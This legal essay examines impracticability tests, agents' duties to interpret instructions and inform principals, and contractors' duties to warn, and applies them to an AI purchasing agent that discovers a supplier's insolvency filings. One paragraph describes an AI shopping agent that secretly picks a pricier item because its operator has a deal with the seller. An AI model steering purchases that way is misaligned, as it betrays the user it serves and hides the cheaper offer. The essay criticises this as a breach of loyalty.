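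Wirtz separates the parties' knowledge most clearly in discussing the Suez Canal. Suppose the shipping industry expected the canal to close, but the carrier quoted a price for the short route anyway. The carrier should get no relief, even if its customer made the same mistake. Suppose instead that the industry had good reason to expect the canal to stay open, but the customer, the US government, had private information that it would probably close. Wirtz thinks the government's information should not count against the carrier at all. Under a strict shared-assumption test, the carrier would lose its defense because the government did not share the assumption that the canal would stay open.

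Wirtz would also make an excused promisor compensate the other party as justice requires. The Restatement already lets courts protect that party, but lawyers seldom ask for this. In one case, another ship damaged a chartered tanker so badly that repairs would have cost $1.5 million, about twice what the tanker was worth. The tanker's owner collected $1,335,000 in insurance. The court excused the owner from the charter, and the customer, which claimed to have lost about $1.28 million, got nothing. When the aluminum producer ALCOA faced a $60 million loss on a long contract, the judge instead rewrote the price formula to leave the company a small profit. The parties settled during the appeal.

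A test of reasonableness gives the judge a good deal of discretion. Wirtz admits that nobody can know in advance exactly what a court will think reasonable, and the Tomlinson case shows how easily a court judging after the event can find against a promisor who "did almost everything right". But a foreseeability test is no more predictable, as the boots and jojoba examples show, and Wirtz's question at least concerns something the promisor could have done differently.

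### The party who can bear the loss more cheaply

In *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, Posner and Rosenfield (1977) argue on economic grounds that a court should place the risk on the superior risk bearer, the party who could have avoided the event or borne its cost more cheaply. For example, a seller can guard goods in its own warehouse against fire more easily than the buyer can, and a large company may be able to insure against a loss that would ruin a small one.

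They expect sensible parties to choose this arrangement themselves. Suppose that covering a risk would cost the seller $100 and the buyer $300. If the contract leaves the risk with the buyer, the seller can offer to take it for an extra $200, leaving each of them $100 better off. When a contract is silent, the court should supply the term the parties would have agreed on. Foresight matters because the party who sees a danger can often deal with it more cheaply, but that party might still be too small to absorb the loss or unable to buy insurance.

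Judges had already reasoned along these lines. In *Transatlantic*, Judge Wright thought shipowners were better placed than their customers to insure against the hazards of war, because shipowners could best estimate the cost of other routes. The Missouri court in the coal case also considered the promisor's resources, since a company with plenty of money and raw materials suffers less from a bad bargain.

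Benoliel (2020), in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, tested whether businesses want such a rule by examining 1,926 commercial contracts that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Shawn Bayern, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that most of the contracts left the ordinary legal rule in place. Of those that changed it, none expressly gave the risk to the superior risk bearer, and few had terms consistent with that approach.

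This is good evidence that sophisticated companies don't want to argue about who is the superior risk bearer. Benoliel had expected this, because the test is costly to apply and its results are uncertain. The study is weaker evidence about the outcomes they prefer. A company might leave the standard rule alone out of habit, or because it would rather negotiate later than pay lawyers to argue about unlikely events now.

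According to Bayern, the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg also thinks courts could not apply the rule in practice, and Bayern argues that parties care about more than cutting the cost of a particular risk. In *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, Johnston (2025) defends a simpler rule on economic grounds. Courts would almost never excuse anyone unless the contract says so, which would let promisees invest with more confidence and give promisors less opportunity to use a crisis as a bargaining tool. Johnston finds that courts behaved much like this during the COVID-19 pandemic. They rarely excused a party because of business restrictions, and when they did, they relied on a force majeure clause, a term listing events that excuse performance. Givati et al. (2024) are less sure that the courts' approach can be described, and call the doctrine "as vague and ambiguous as ever".

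### Four tests and one metal supplier

Wirtz compares the shared-assumption test with his own in a hypothetical about a manufacturer that needs the metal thallium for its main product. The manufacturer knows that governments sometimes nationalize profitable mines. It rejects several suppliers because they insist on clauses that would raise the price or excuse them if something went wrong, and it signs with one that promises a fixed price without conditions. That supplier has not foreseen nationalization. The mining country's government then nationalizes the mines and restricts supply, and the supplier can no longer cover its costs.

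In the second version, thallium is a small part of the manufacturer's costs and the market has been stable for years. Every supplier is willing to offer a fixed price, and the manufacturer picks this one for the quality of its metal. Kazakhstan, a US ally in the story, then nationalizes its mines, which surprises everyone.

Assuming that the supplier's losses are severe enough to count as impracticability, the tests would probably give these results:

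| Test | Only the manufacturer foresaw nationalization | Neither party foresaw it |
|---|---|---|
| What the promisor could have foreseen | Supplier bound | Supplier excused, unless the court sets the bar very low |
| Assumption both parties made | Supplier bound | Supplier excused only if it can prove what the manufacturer assumed |
| Reasonable assumption | Uncertain, though the supplier looks careless | Supplier excused, but owes fair compensation |
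| Superior risk bearer | Uncertain without the cost of insurance | Supplier probably excused |

In the first version, the supplier loses under the foreseeability bar because its competitors' clauses show that people in the trade could see the danger. The supplier's own failure to think of it is no defense. The supplier also loses under the shared-assumption test, because the manufacturer can produce internal memos showing that it expected trouble and so never shared the supplier's assumption.

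Under Wirtz's own test, those memos are relevant but not decisive. The supplier can reply that no government had ever nationalized a thallium mine, so the manufacturer must either risk a trial or agree to a higher price. Wirtz concedes that this is a bad result for a company that looked ahead when its supplier arguably did not. The economic test could go either way, because the other suppliers' clauses suggest that suppliers find this risk expensive to carry, but the manufacturer's search for a fixed price suggests that it didn't want the risk either.

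When neither party foresaw the event, the supplier has a much better case. Its assumption was reasonable, and the manufacturer could probably absorb a higher price for such a small ingredient. A court following *Bende* might still object that governments sometimes nationalize industries, so the event was foreseeable in a loose sense. The shared-assumption test is a bigger problem, because the supplier can't know what the manufacturer assumed. Wirtz imagines a memo in which one executive was mildly worried about Indonesia. That memo could defeat a good claim, even though the event happened in a different country.

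### Whether the party who knew should have spoken

None of the four tests depends on whether the manufacturer should have warned the supplier. On the shared-assumption test, having known of the danger helps the manufacturer, because its memos become its best evidence. If it had mentioned its worry before signing, the supplier might have asked for the same clause as its competitors.

The foreseeability bar gives promisors some reason to disclose risks they know about. After *Walton Harvey*, a hotel owner who knows that the local authority may take the building should ask for a clause about it, and asking reveals the risk to the other side. The bar gives promisees no reason to disclose, since a promisee loses nothing by keeping quiet while the promisor makes a rash commitment. Wirtz's test doesn't give them a reason either. He says the government's secret knowledge about the canal shouldn't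 hurt the carrier, but he doesn't say the government should have shared it.

The law often relies on the less informed party to ask questions. In a 1970s case reported in the Estates Gazette, a developer buying a property for £1.7 million asked whether it was listed as a historic building and was correctly told that it was not. The government listed it just after the contract was signed, which removed most of the property's value, but the Court of Appeal still held the developer to the purchase. The developer knew what to ask about, but a rule that relies on questions offers little protection to a party who is unaware of the danger.

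Wirtz comes closest to the issue in a footnote about the jojoba land. If the sellers had known there was no water and said nothing, their conduct "would have bordered on fraud", but sellers with no view on the matter did nothing wrong. The thallium manufacturer falls between these cases, because it knew of a serious risk but did not know that anything would happen.

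## What an agent who knows more owes the principal

The thallium manufacturer could keep its worries to itself because it and the supplier were on opposite sides of a bargain. An agent is much less free to stay silent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship. The agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and must be loyal to the principal in everything connected with the job. If the firm had told a human employee to prepay the supplier, and the employee had read the court filings first, these rules would settle most of what the employee owed the firm, but it is less certain whether they cover software.

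### Reading an instruction at the moment of acting

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the reporter (chief drafter) for that Restatement. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal. An agent must work out what the principal wants, whereas a trustee decides what would be best for the beneficiaries. DeMott holds that an agent must interpret instructions the way the agent reasonably understands the principal would want at the time the agent decides how to act.

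Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints, is similar. If the agent knows what the principal meant, the agent should follow that meaning. Otherwise the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context, which includes circumstances the agent knows about and the principal may not. So a human agent would have to use the court filings to work out what the buyer wants.

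The agent must also consider the principal's objectives. Suppose the owner of a menagerie tells the agent who buys its animals to buy no more horses, and a dealer then offers the agent a zebra. If the reason was that visitors were bored with horses, the owner may welcome the zebra. If the reason was that the stables are full, the owner won't want a zebra, or even a camel, which is clearly not a horse. The agent needs some idea of the reason for the instruction to tell what it covers.

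The reason for an instruction can disappear after it is given. Suppose a menagerie's owner tells an agent to stop buying horses because the menagerie has enough, and a week later a disease kills most of them. The agent now has good grounds to think the owner would want more. But the owner may have decided to give up horses altogether, so the agent should check before buying any.

Suppose a military patrol has orders to observe the enemy and avoid contact, and it comes across an unguarded enemy general. Headquarters, the principal here, probably never imagined such a chance, and capturing a general could be worth far more than the information the patrol was sent to collect. But headquarters may know something that the patrol, its agent, does not. It might be reading the general's messages or secretly negotiating his surrender, and a capture would ruin either plan.

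The purchasing agent similarly knows about the filings, but the buyer may know that the supplier's parent company has promised to cover its debts, or that the buyer's own firm has no other source for the part. Foreseeing one contingency doesn't make the agent better informed about the whole deal. The agent therefore has good reason to tell the buyer what it found, but only weak reason to cancel the payment on its own.

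### When the agent's authority ends

Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority only if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way. Under § 3.09(2), that authority ends if circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". Suppose that the day after the buyer gives the instruction, the supplier announces that it is closing and will deliver nothing more. A human agent who hears the news no longer has authority to send the $100,000, even though the buyer never withdrew the instruction.

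The original example is less clear. If the supplier's filings are older than the instruction, no new circumstance has arisen, and the question is whether the agent could ever have reasonably believed that the buyer wanted to pay. A 30% risk is also much weaker evidence than an announced closure. The agent can reasonably conclude that most firms wouldn't prepay on those terms, but this buyer may be trying to keep the supplier in business.

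An agent who guesses wrong can breach its duty either by paying or by refusing to pay. If the agent pays without authority, it has breached its duty under § 8.09 and may have to compensate the firm for its loss. The supplier can probably keep the money, because an agent's loss of actual authority doesn't by itself affect a third party who reasonably believes the agent still has it. If the agent refuses to pay and the buyer did want to go ahead, the agent has breached its duty to obey lawful instructions, also under § 8.09.

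The buyer could approve the payment afterwards. But DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* explains that this approval, known as ratification, counts only if the principal knows the material facts about what the agent did. A buyer who approved a monthly list of payments without hearing about the filings would probably not have ratified this one.

### The duty to inform

The agent can avoid most of this difficulty by telling the buyer about the filings, and § 8.11 generally requires it to. Under that section, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's duties and that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) quotes the 1958 version of the rule, which applied to relevant information that, "as the agent has notice, the principal would desire to have".

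The duty depends on what the agent knows and whether the information matters, so it applies even if the principal doesn't ask a question like the developer's about the historic building. This makes it especially useful to an unaware buyer.

A Delaware court applied the duty in *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016). Yahoo's chief executive was hiring a second-in-command and did not tell the board about important changes to that person's pay. The court held that the chief executive may have breached the duties to inform the board and to obey its directions about the hiring.

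An agent need not pass on information if doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else, as when a lawyer learns a secret from another client. This exception could matter for AI agents, since one provider may serve thousands of firms. If the purchasing agent had learned of the supplier's troubles from another customer's private files, the same principle would probably prevent it from telling the buyer.

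DeMott uses the example of a real estate agent, Dora, to distinguish between having reason to know something and being someone who should know it. Dora notices little piles of sawdust around a building's foundation. She knows that they suggest termites, but she doesn't look further because she wants the sale to go through. She therefore has reason to know that the building probably has termites. If she had never inspected the building, she wouldn't have had this reason to know, but it might still be true that she should have known about the termites, because she may have owed her client an inspection.

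Similarly, an agent that sees the supplier's name on a list of insolvency petitions and doesn't open the file has reason to know of the danger. An agent that never looks at court records should know of the danger only if checking them was part of its job.

Section 8.08 helps determine what the job includes. An agent must act with the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". A clerk who only sends out payments wouldn't normally search court records, but a credit analyst would. If the clerk is a former insolvency lawyer, a court can take this into account when deciding whether the clerk was careful enough. An agent who claims to have special skill must meet the standard of agents who have it, even if the claim is false.

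If this rule applied to software, advertising could matter a lot. A provider that promotes its agent as an expert at vetting suppliers would struggle to argue that nobody expected the agent to read the filings. But the parties can raise or lower the standard by agreement, and many providers would presumably try to lower it.

### Principals who would rather not know

A principal can also ask for less information. Under Section 8.06, the principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as the agent buying supplies from a company it owns. The agent must normally first disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the decision, but may leave out facts that the principal has indicated they already know or do not wish to know. DeMott notes that the duty to inform is similarly subject to the principal's wishes.

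Some buyers mean it when they say they don't want to hear about credit risk. They may have too many suppliers to review each one, and an agent that keeps raising the subject is ignoring an instruction. A buyer who says "just get it done" is harder to interpret. Consent under § 8.06 must concern a particular act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. By analogy, a refusal to hear about credit ratings probably covers the court filings too. A general request for speed probably doesn't, because a buyer who has never thought about insolvency can hardly have decided to do without information about it.

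Some principals aren't free to choose ignorance. According to DeMott, corporate directors owe the company duties of their own, which limit how far they can shield themselves from facts that senior officers know.

### Rules on departing from instructions

In civil-law countries, an agreement to carry out business for someone else is called a mandate. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, lets the person doing the work (the mandatary) depart from instructions if they may assume that the other person would approve knowing the facts. The mandatary must first notify that person and wait for a decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. The basic rules on mandates cover unpaid work, but § 675 extends § 665 to paid contracts for managing someone's affairs.

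The Swiss rule, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Obligationenrecht*, is stricter. A mandatary may depart from instructions only if circumstances make it impossible to get permission and it is safe to assume the principal would have given it. Under a similar rule in the California Civil Code, dating from 1872, an agent may disobey if doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal.

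California's test is about the principal's interest, whereas the German and Swiss tests are about what the principal would approve. The tests usually give the same result, but they could differ if the buyer is deliberately supporting a weak supplier. In that case, an agent might feel justified in withholding the payment if it considers only the firm's financial interest, but it has more reason to hesitate if it considers what the buyer would approve. The German and Swiss tests fit better with DeMott's view of the agent as an extension of the principal.

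In the prepayment case, the agent can presumably reach the buyer by phone or message, so under all three rules it should do so before departing from the instruction. If the discount expired at midnight and nobody answered, the agent would have to decide whether the buyer would rather lose a $20,000 saving or take a 30% chance of losing $100,000.

These rules apply when an agent wants to disobey. An agent that pays the supplier is following its instructions, so it doesn't need permission under § 665, even if the premise is doubtful. The duty to report has to cover this case. Section 666 of the German code requires the mandatary to provide "the necessary reports", which could well include a warning about the supplier, although it doesn't define "necessary".

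### When the agent's knowledge counts as the principal's

An agent's silence can also damage the principal's position against third parties, because of a rule called imputation. If an agent knows a fact material to its duties, the law generally treats the principal as knowing it too in dealings with those parties, even if the agent never passed it on.

In DeMott's first illustration, an art collector named Isabella wants land for a museum. Her agent, Bernard, finds a site and then learns that Maisie has an unrecorded lien on it, which is a claim against the land as security for a debt. Bernard completes the purchase without telling Isabella. If Isabella had known about the lien, she would have taken the land subject to it. Because Bernard knew, she is in the same position as if he had told her, and Maisie can enforce her claim.

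In the second illustration, Bernard sells one of Isabella's paintings as a Vermeer, knowing it is a forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine, but she may still be liable to the buyer for fraud because Bernard's knowledge counts as hers.

Imputation can also prevent a principal from suing. If Bernard had been working for the buyer of the painting, his knowledge of the forgery would defeat the buyer's fraud claim against the seller. Similarly, if the parts supplier had falsely assured the firm that its own finances were sound and the firm sued, the supplier could reply that the firm's agent had read the court filings, so the firm was not deceived.

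Imputation could also affect the excuse of impracticability. Suppose a seller's agent learns that a government is likely to ban exports of a product, says nothing to the seller, and signs a contract to deliver it. When the ban takes effect, the seller asks a court to excuse its failure to deliver. A court that applied both imputation and the foreseeability bar would probably refuse, because the agent's foresight would count as the seller's. The seller would be in the same position as the hotel's owners in *Walton Harvey*, even though it had no warning itself.

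This seems harsh, but the alternative would be unfair to the other party. If courts considered only what principals knew personally, a principal could gain an advantage by sending an agent and asking not to hear bad news. Outsiders can seldom prove such an understanding. DeMott also points out that an agent's silence often results from the terms the principal set. Bernard earns a commission only if the sale goes through, so Isabella has given him a reason to keep quiet about the lien.

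Imputation has several limits. The law doesn't treat a principal as knowing a fact that the agent had forgotten by the time it acted. American courts mostly disregard where an agent learned something, but English courts give this more weight. In an 1884 case, a company secretary heard at a relative's funeral that someone had a claim on some of the company's shares. The court refused to impute the information to the company, because the secretary wasn't acting for it at the funeral.

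Another exception applies when an agent acts against the principal. If the seller of the land had bribed Bernard to hide the lien, Isabella would generally not be charged with his knowledge. His wish to earn a commission isn't enough for the exception, since he was still doing what Isabella had hired him to do.

An agent also can't use imputation as a defense against its own principal. In *Zendejas v. Redman* (2016), a father hired an agent to find a horse for his son, a championship rider. The agent concealed important parts of the horse's history and didn't disclose that he was also acting for its owner. The horse proved untrainable. When the father sued, the agent argued that the father must be treated as knowing everything the agent knew, and so couldn't have relied on what he was told. The court rejected this because imputation protects only third parties. An agent who stays silent can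 therefore leave the principal bound to the other side and still be liable to the principal for the loss.

### Whether these rules reach AI agents

Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, explains that the law defines categories of behavior and attaches consequences to each. If an AI system doesn't count as an agent, an agent's duties, including loyalty, don't automatically apply to it. The Restatement's definition requires one person to agree to act for another, but AI systems are not legal persons, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one to accept a fiduciary duty.

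Courts have rejected claims of agency when the relationship didn't meet the legal definition. In 2013, the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not agents of the state, because they answered to no one and owed the state no fiduciary duty. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, travelers had named a price for a hotel room, and the website had found cheaper rooms and kept the difference. The travelers argued that Priceline was their agent and should have told them, but the court found no agency relationship and ruled against them. A service can therefore shop for a customer without owing the legal duties of an agent.

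Section 3.05 of the Restatement gives some support to the other side. It separates the power to bind a principal from the capacity to bear duties and liabilities, so someone who can't be held fully liable may still be able to act as an agent. But the section refers to "any person", so it doesn't settle whether an AI qualifies.

*AI Agents and the Law* argues that agency law should guide how companies build AI agents, even though the law can't punish software the way it punishes people. In one of its examples, an AI agent looks for an item under $500. It finds the item at $450 and $425, and picks the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

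The paper suggests adding loyalty to the values that developers train into AI systems, and making clear to sellers whom an agent represents. It predicts that courts may draw on agency law when deciding who is liable for an agent's mistakes, but leaves open whether the company that trained the agent or the company that deployed it would have to pay.

*Generative Gap Filling* suggests that courts treat the prompt as evidence. A court that did so wouldn't need to decide whether the software is an agent, but this wouldn't give the buyer anyone to sue if the software had read the filings and not disclosed what was in them.

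Developers can adopt DeMott's account of instructions as a design standard whether or not a court would enforce it. An AI agent doesn't need to be a legal person to read an instruction in light of what it knows and report doubts to the buyer. Duties that lead to compensation are harder to transfer to an AI agent, because software has no money. The firm would need a claim against the provider, and under current law the most reliable way to get one is probably a contract in which the provider promises that the agent will report material facts.

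Courts could decide either way on whether to impute an AI agent's knowledge to its principal. If a program is only a tool, it has no knowledge to impute. DeMott compares a printed catalog that contains a mistake with a human agent who unknowingly repeats the principal's lie, and a court might see software as more like the catalog. But the main argument for imputation also applies to AI agents. If a firm were not responsible for what its software found, it would be better off using software than reading the documents itself.

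A court that extended the rule to AI would have to decide what it means for software to know something. A human agent may honestly forget a filing, and it is often hard to prove otherwise, while an AI agent's logs could show exactly when it opened the filing, even among thousands of other documents. But a log entry doesn't prove that the agent recognized the danger. If courts treated the firm as knowing every document its agent had opened, the firm could lose an excuse or a fraud claim because of a page that no one at the firm had seen.

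## Duties to warn between parties who are not agent and principal

A builder is not usually the client's agent, so an agent's general duty to inform doesn't apply. Nineteenth-century courts expected builders to protect themselves through the contract, even when the client's own plans caused the problem.

In 1868, the contractor Leonard and his partners agreed to build a three-story building in St. Paul, Minnesota, for Stees and others, who supplied the plans. In *Bast v. Leonard* (1870), a neighbor alleged that the building was nearly ready for its roof when it fell onto the property next door. Leonard's second attempt also collapsed. The ground was quicksand, and the building could stand only if someone drained the whole site first.

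When the owners sued in *Stees v. Leonard* (1874), Leonard, the builder, replied that their plans called for footings too weak for quicksand. The court held that he should have substituted stronger footings or drained the site. It blamed his hardship on his unqualified promise.

Wirtz sees signs in the opinion that Leonard foresaw he might hit quicksand, and infers from his unqualified promise that he thought he wouldn't. The owners' assumptions are far from clear. Wirtz thinks Leonard might still lose today, but would have a better chance because courts now ask whether performance is impracticable instead of impossible.

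The court held Leonard responsible for the building, but not for failing to warn the owners. If he suspected quicksand, telling them might have saved both sides a good deal of money, since they could have tested the ground before construction began.

### When an English contractor must speak

English courts took decades to agree that a contractor could have a duty to warn a client about the client's own design. SCL's *Is There a Duty to Warn?* (2003), an article for technology suppliers, begins its history with *Lynch v. Thorne* (1956). A builder had followed a detailed specification for a house with a solid brick outside wall nine inches thick. Anyone in the trade would have known this was a bad design, and damp soon made part of the house uninhabitable. The Court of Appeal held that the builder had promised only to follow the plan.

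In the 1980s, Judge Newey took a different view. He thought it "absurd" for a contractor to carry on with a design it believed would not work. He reasoned that if someone had asked both sides about this when they signed, they would have agreed at once that the contractor should tell the architect, so the contract contained an implied duty to do so.

In *Lindenberg v. Canning* (1992), the judge applied the duty to warn to a builder who apparently hadn't noticed anything wrong. The client's plans marked some walls around the chimneys as not load-bearing. The builder removed those walls without propping up the floors above, which sagged. The judge said any competent builder would have had "grave doubts" about the plans and raised them with the surveyor.

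Other judges disagreed. In a case about defective floors in a book warehouse built for Oxford University Press, the judge saw practical difficulties in requiring builders to question a design that the client had commissioned from an expert.

The Court of Appeal considered both lines of cases in *Plant Construction v. Clive Adams* (1999). Ford had hired Plant to install engine mounts at a research center in Essex, and Plant had subcontracted some of the work to JMH. Ford's representative told JMH how to prop up the roof while it dug underneath. isurv's *Plant Construction plc v Clive Adams Associates* records that JMH's site agent and a firm of consulting engineers both thought the props inadequate and said so. JMH followed the order anyway and the roof fell in, though nobody was hurt.

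JMH argued that it had no duty to warn about someone else's design. The court held that JMH had to work with the skill and care of an ordinarily competent contractor, which included warning Plant of an obvious danger that JMH could see. The trial judge had made JMH liable for 20% of the damages, according to *Contractor's duty to warn restated*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS. The Court of Appeal left open whether a contractor must warn of a dangerous defect it has failed to notice, and whether it must warn of a defect that isn't dangerous.

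Later judges have partly answered the first question. In *Cleightonhills v. Bembridge Marine* (2012), quoted in Designing Buildings' *Duty to warn in construction*, Mr Justice Akenhead said that the duty between parties to a contract may extend to dangers a party should have noticed "by reason of its involvement". But he did not blame the steel fabricators for missing a flaw in the structural design. Their job was to carry out the engineer's design, and CMS's *Contractors’ obligations to identify and warn of deficiencies in design* explains that they wouldn't normally question it unless the error was as plain as a missing beam.

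The same judge decided *Goldswain v. Beltec* (2015). A couple in London paid engineers £1,350 to design an enlarged cellar and hired a building firm to dig it. For another £200, an engineer inspected the first section of new foundation. He saw that the builders had built it incorrectly, told them to redo it, and explained the drawings to them. The builders never cast the concrete slab that the design relied on. Two months after the visit, the couple and their neighbors heard the house breaking apart and ran out before it collapsed.

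The judge cleared the engineers because one faulty section did not yet endanger the house, and nobody had shown that the engineer should have realized the builders lacked the skill for the job. PNBA's *Goldswain (and Anor) v Beltec Limited (t/a BCS Consulting) (and Anor)* (2015) sets out the principles he drew from earlier cases. The duty to warn is part of a professional's ordinary duty of care, so it depends on what the professional agreed to do. It often arises when there is an obvious and significant danger to people or property. It can also arise when a careful professional ought to have known of such a danger, but a court is unlikely to blame someone for missing a mere possibility of future danger.

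Gatehouse Law's *The structural engineer's professional duty to warn and Goldswain v Beltec Ltd* is more skeptical, arguing that courts have often discussed a wider duty but have consistently found a duty to warn only where the contract required inspection or supervision, or where someone saw an obvious danger and said nothing. *Lindenberg* looks like an exception, although the error in that case was plain on the drawings.

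### Warnings about money

In the prepayment example, the purchasing agent's court filings point to a risk only to the firm's money, so the second question matters more. *J Murphy v. Johnston Precast* (2008) gives some reason to think physical danger isn't essential. A supplier sold plastic water pipe for a tunnel in London and learned only afterwards that the tunnel would be filled with foam concrete. Part of the pipe later burst.

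In the judgment, which the National Archives publishes, the judge held that the supplier had not promised pipe suitable for foam concrete, because the buyer hadn't mentioned foam concrete before the sale. But he held that the supplier had to warn the buyer if it knew, or reasonably ought to have known, that foam concrete might cause problems for the pipe. He thought it would be absurd to let the supplier keep quiet just because it learned of the risk after signing. The supplier won on this point because nothing it knew or should have known would have alerted it to the risk.

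A purchasing agent that finds the court filings halfway through its task is in a similar position to the pipe supplier, because it also learns of the problem after agreeing to do the job.

In *Stephenson Blake v. Streets Heaver*, a manufacturer hired a consultant to help it choose a computer system. The judge held that the consultant had to warn "in plain terms" if no suitable system existed. It also had to check that the supplier it recommended was financially stable enough to support the system for a substantial period. The consultant had relied on what the supplier told it, which wasn't enough.

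Some contracts make the duty explicit. Under the NEC contracts, a family of standard forms for construction work, both sides must give early warning of anything that may delay the work or raise its cost. A contractor who fails to warn may still get compensation, but only for effects that an early warning would not have prevented.

### When the client insists

In *Plant*, the subcontractor JMH lost even though it had warned Plant about the props. According to CMS's *Is there a duty to warn?*, the court thought JMH should have objected more insistently and, as a last resort, refused to do the work. Building Law Monthly's *Sub-contractors, Inadequate Work Programmes and the Duty to Warn* concludes that a subcontractor who gives way against its better judgment may be liable for not arguing hard enough.

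The court also had to consider whether a stronger protest would have made any difference. SCL points out that people on large projects often circulate written warnings and lists of risks that nobody acts on. A claimant therefore needs good evidence that they would have listened. The Court of Appeal sent this question back to the trial judge. Building Law Monthly's *Causation and Concurrent Cause* reports that the judge did not require proof that the roof would have stayed up if JMH had protested properly. It was enough that JMH's failure was one of two causes that worked together.

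The duty to refuse makes sense when a roof may fall on people who had no say in the decision, but it is much harder to justify when the client is risking only its own money. A buyer who reads the filings and still wants to pay may be making a mistake, but the firm is entitled to make it. The requirement in *Plant* that the warning be hard to miss still applies. An agent that mentions the filings on the ninth page of a log has probably not done enough.

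### Bidders who must ask

In US government contracting, the duty to warn is a duty to ask questions. Courts normally interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that wrote it, here the government, but a bidder loses this advantage if it didn't ask about a patent, or obvious, ambiguity. Blank Rome's *New Federal Circuit Guidance Regarding Patent and Latent Ambiguities* gives the usual test for a patent ambiguity, which is whether reasonable care could have revealed an obvious and significant omission or inconsistency. A bidder doesn't have to ask about a latent ambiguity, which reasonable care would not have revealed.

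Actual knowledge also triggers the duty. The bidder in *Beacon Construction Company of Massachusetts v. United States* (1963) knew of a discrepancy before it worked out its price. It relied on its own reading instead of asking the government, which had promised to issue its answers to bidders' questions as additions to the specifications. The Court of Claims held that a bidder who is on notice of an "incipient problem" and neglects to solve it cannot then rely on the rule against the drafter.

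The discrepancy doesn't have to be dangerous or even very expensive. In the Federal Circuit's *Lebolo-Watts Constructors v. Secretary of the Army* (2022), an Army drawing showed two circuit breakers in bold and the others in light gray. The contractor later tried to recover costs from a dispute over the breakers. PubKGroup's *Latency or Patency of Ambiguity Depends on Importance of Ambiguous Clause* explains that the contractor failed because the requirement was patently ambiguous and it had never asked about it.

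The Maryland State Board of Contract Appeals made a similar distinction for state contracts in *Appeal of Martin G. Imbach, Inc* (1983). A contractor must report major errors that it detects in the specifications, but the board will protect a contractor that innocently reads an ambiguity in its own favor.

A bidder who fails to ask usually just loses the dispute over what the contract means, whereas JMH had to pay damages. A bidder who asks has met the duty, and the government can then decide what it wants. The rule reduces the profit that Herweg and Schmidt's bidders could make by hiding a flaw, but only if the flaw is obvious or the government can prove that the bidder spotted it.

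### What the government must share

The government has a matching duty under the superior-knowledge doctrine. In *Helene Curtis v. United States*, which the Court of Claims also decided in 1963, a company agreed to make disinfectant powder for the Army and priced the job as simple mixing. The Army had sponsored research on the product and knew that one ingredient would have to be ground first, which cost much more. The court accepted that the government does not owe its contractors an agent's loyalty, but held that it could not stay silent and let this company enter a ruinous contract.

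A contractor who relies on the doctrine today must show that it lacked a vital fact affecting the cost or length of the work, and that the government knew this and didn't disclose the fact. The contractor must also show that it had no reason to look for the information, and that the specifications misled it or gave no hint that it should ask.

So the doctrine applies only if the government actually had the knowledge, and it protects only contractors who were not careless themselves. The buyer who could have found the insolvency warning through the firm's credit-rating service would probably fail a test like this. Such a test may be reasonable between a government and an experienced manufacturer, but an agent would have little reason to withhold the filings because the buyer should have looked them up.

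### Silence as a misstatement

Parties negotiating an ordinary American contract can usually keep what they know to themselves. Section 161(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts makes an exception if one party knows that disclosing a fact would correct the other's mistake about a basic assumption on which the other is making the contract, and if silence amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. The silence then counts as an assertion that the fact does not exist, and someone who signs because of it can often cancel the contract, just as if the other side had lied.

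An unaware party can be mistaken in the relevant sense, because the mistake need not be a conscious belief. In an example from the Restatement's commentary, someone buying an annuity that depends on another person's life assumes that the person is alive, even if the possibility of their death has never come up.

The section is also limited to existing facts that the silent party actually knows. It doesn't cover predictions or facts the party should have noticed but didn't. If the parts supplier had asked the firm to prepay while hiding an insolvency petition, § 161(b) might well apply to the petition. It would be less help against the thallium manufacturer, which knew only that some governments nationalize mines.

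The requirement of good faith can allow people to profit from what they have learned. In the Restatement's example, a buyer who learns from government surveys that land contains valuable minerals may buy it without telling the owner, but a buyer who learned this by trespassing may not.

### Information that someone paid to find

Anthony Kronman, a Yale law professor, gave the best-known economic explanation of this distinction in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). He separates information that people acquire deliberately, at a cost, from information they come across by chance. A mining company pays for surveys because it hopes to buy promising land cheaply. If it had to tell landowners what it found, they would raise their prices, and the company would stop paying for surveys. Forcing people to reveal something they learned by chance doesn't discourage such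 spending, since they spent nothing to learn it.

Courts can't easily find out how each person learned each fact, so Kronman would apply the distinction to kinds of information. Homeowners often learn about termites just by living in the house, and they have good reason to check for them anyway, so a seller should disclose them. Traders usually work to get market news. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant heard before the public that the War of 1812 was over, and bought tobacco from a seller who hadn't heard. The price soon rose by 30 to 50%. The Supreme Court said the merchant had no duty to share the news.

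*Laidlaw* also shows a weakness in the argument. Everyone in New Orleans was about to hear the news, so the merchant's head start made him richer without making anyone's tobacco more useful. In their textbook *Law and Economics*, Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen would give more protection to information that creates wealth, such as the location of minerals, than to information that only moves it from one person to another.

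An AI agent seems to have little basis for using Kronman's defense against the person it works for. The defense exists to reward the search, but the buyer's firm has already paid for this one through a subscription or assigned it to the agent as a task. The agent therefore has a reason to read the filings without profiting from them at the firm's expense. If developers want it to search harder, they can reward it for searching.

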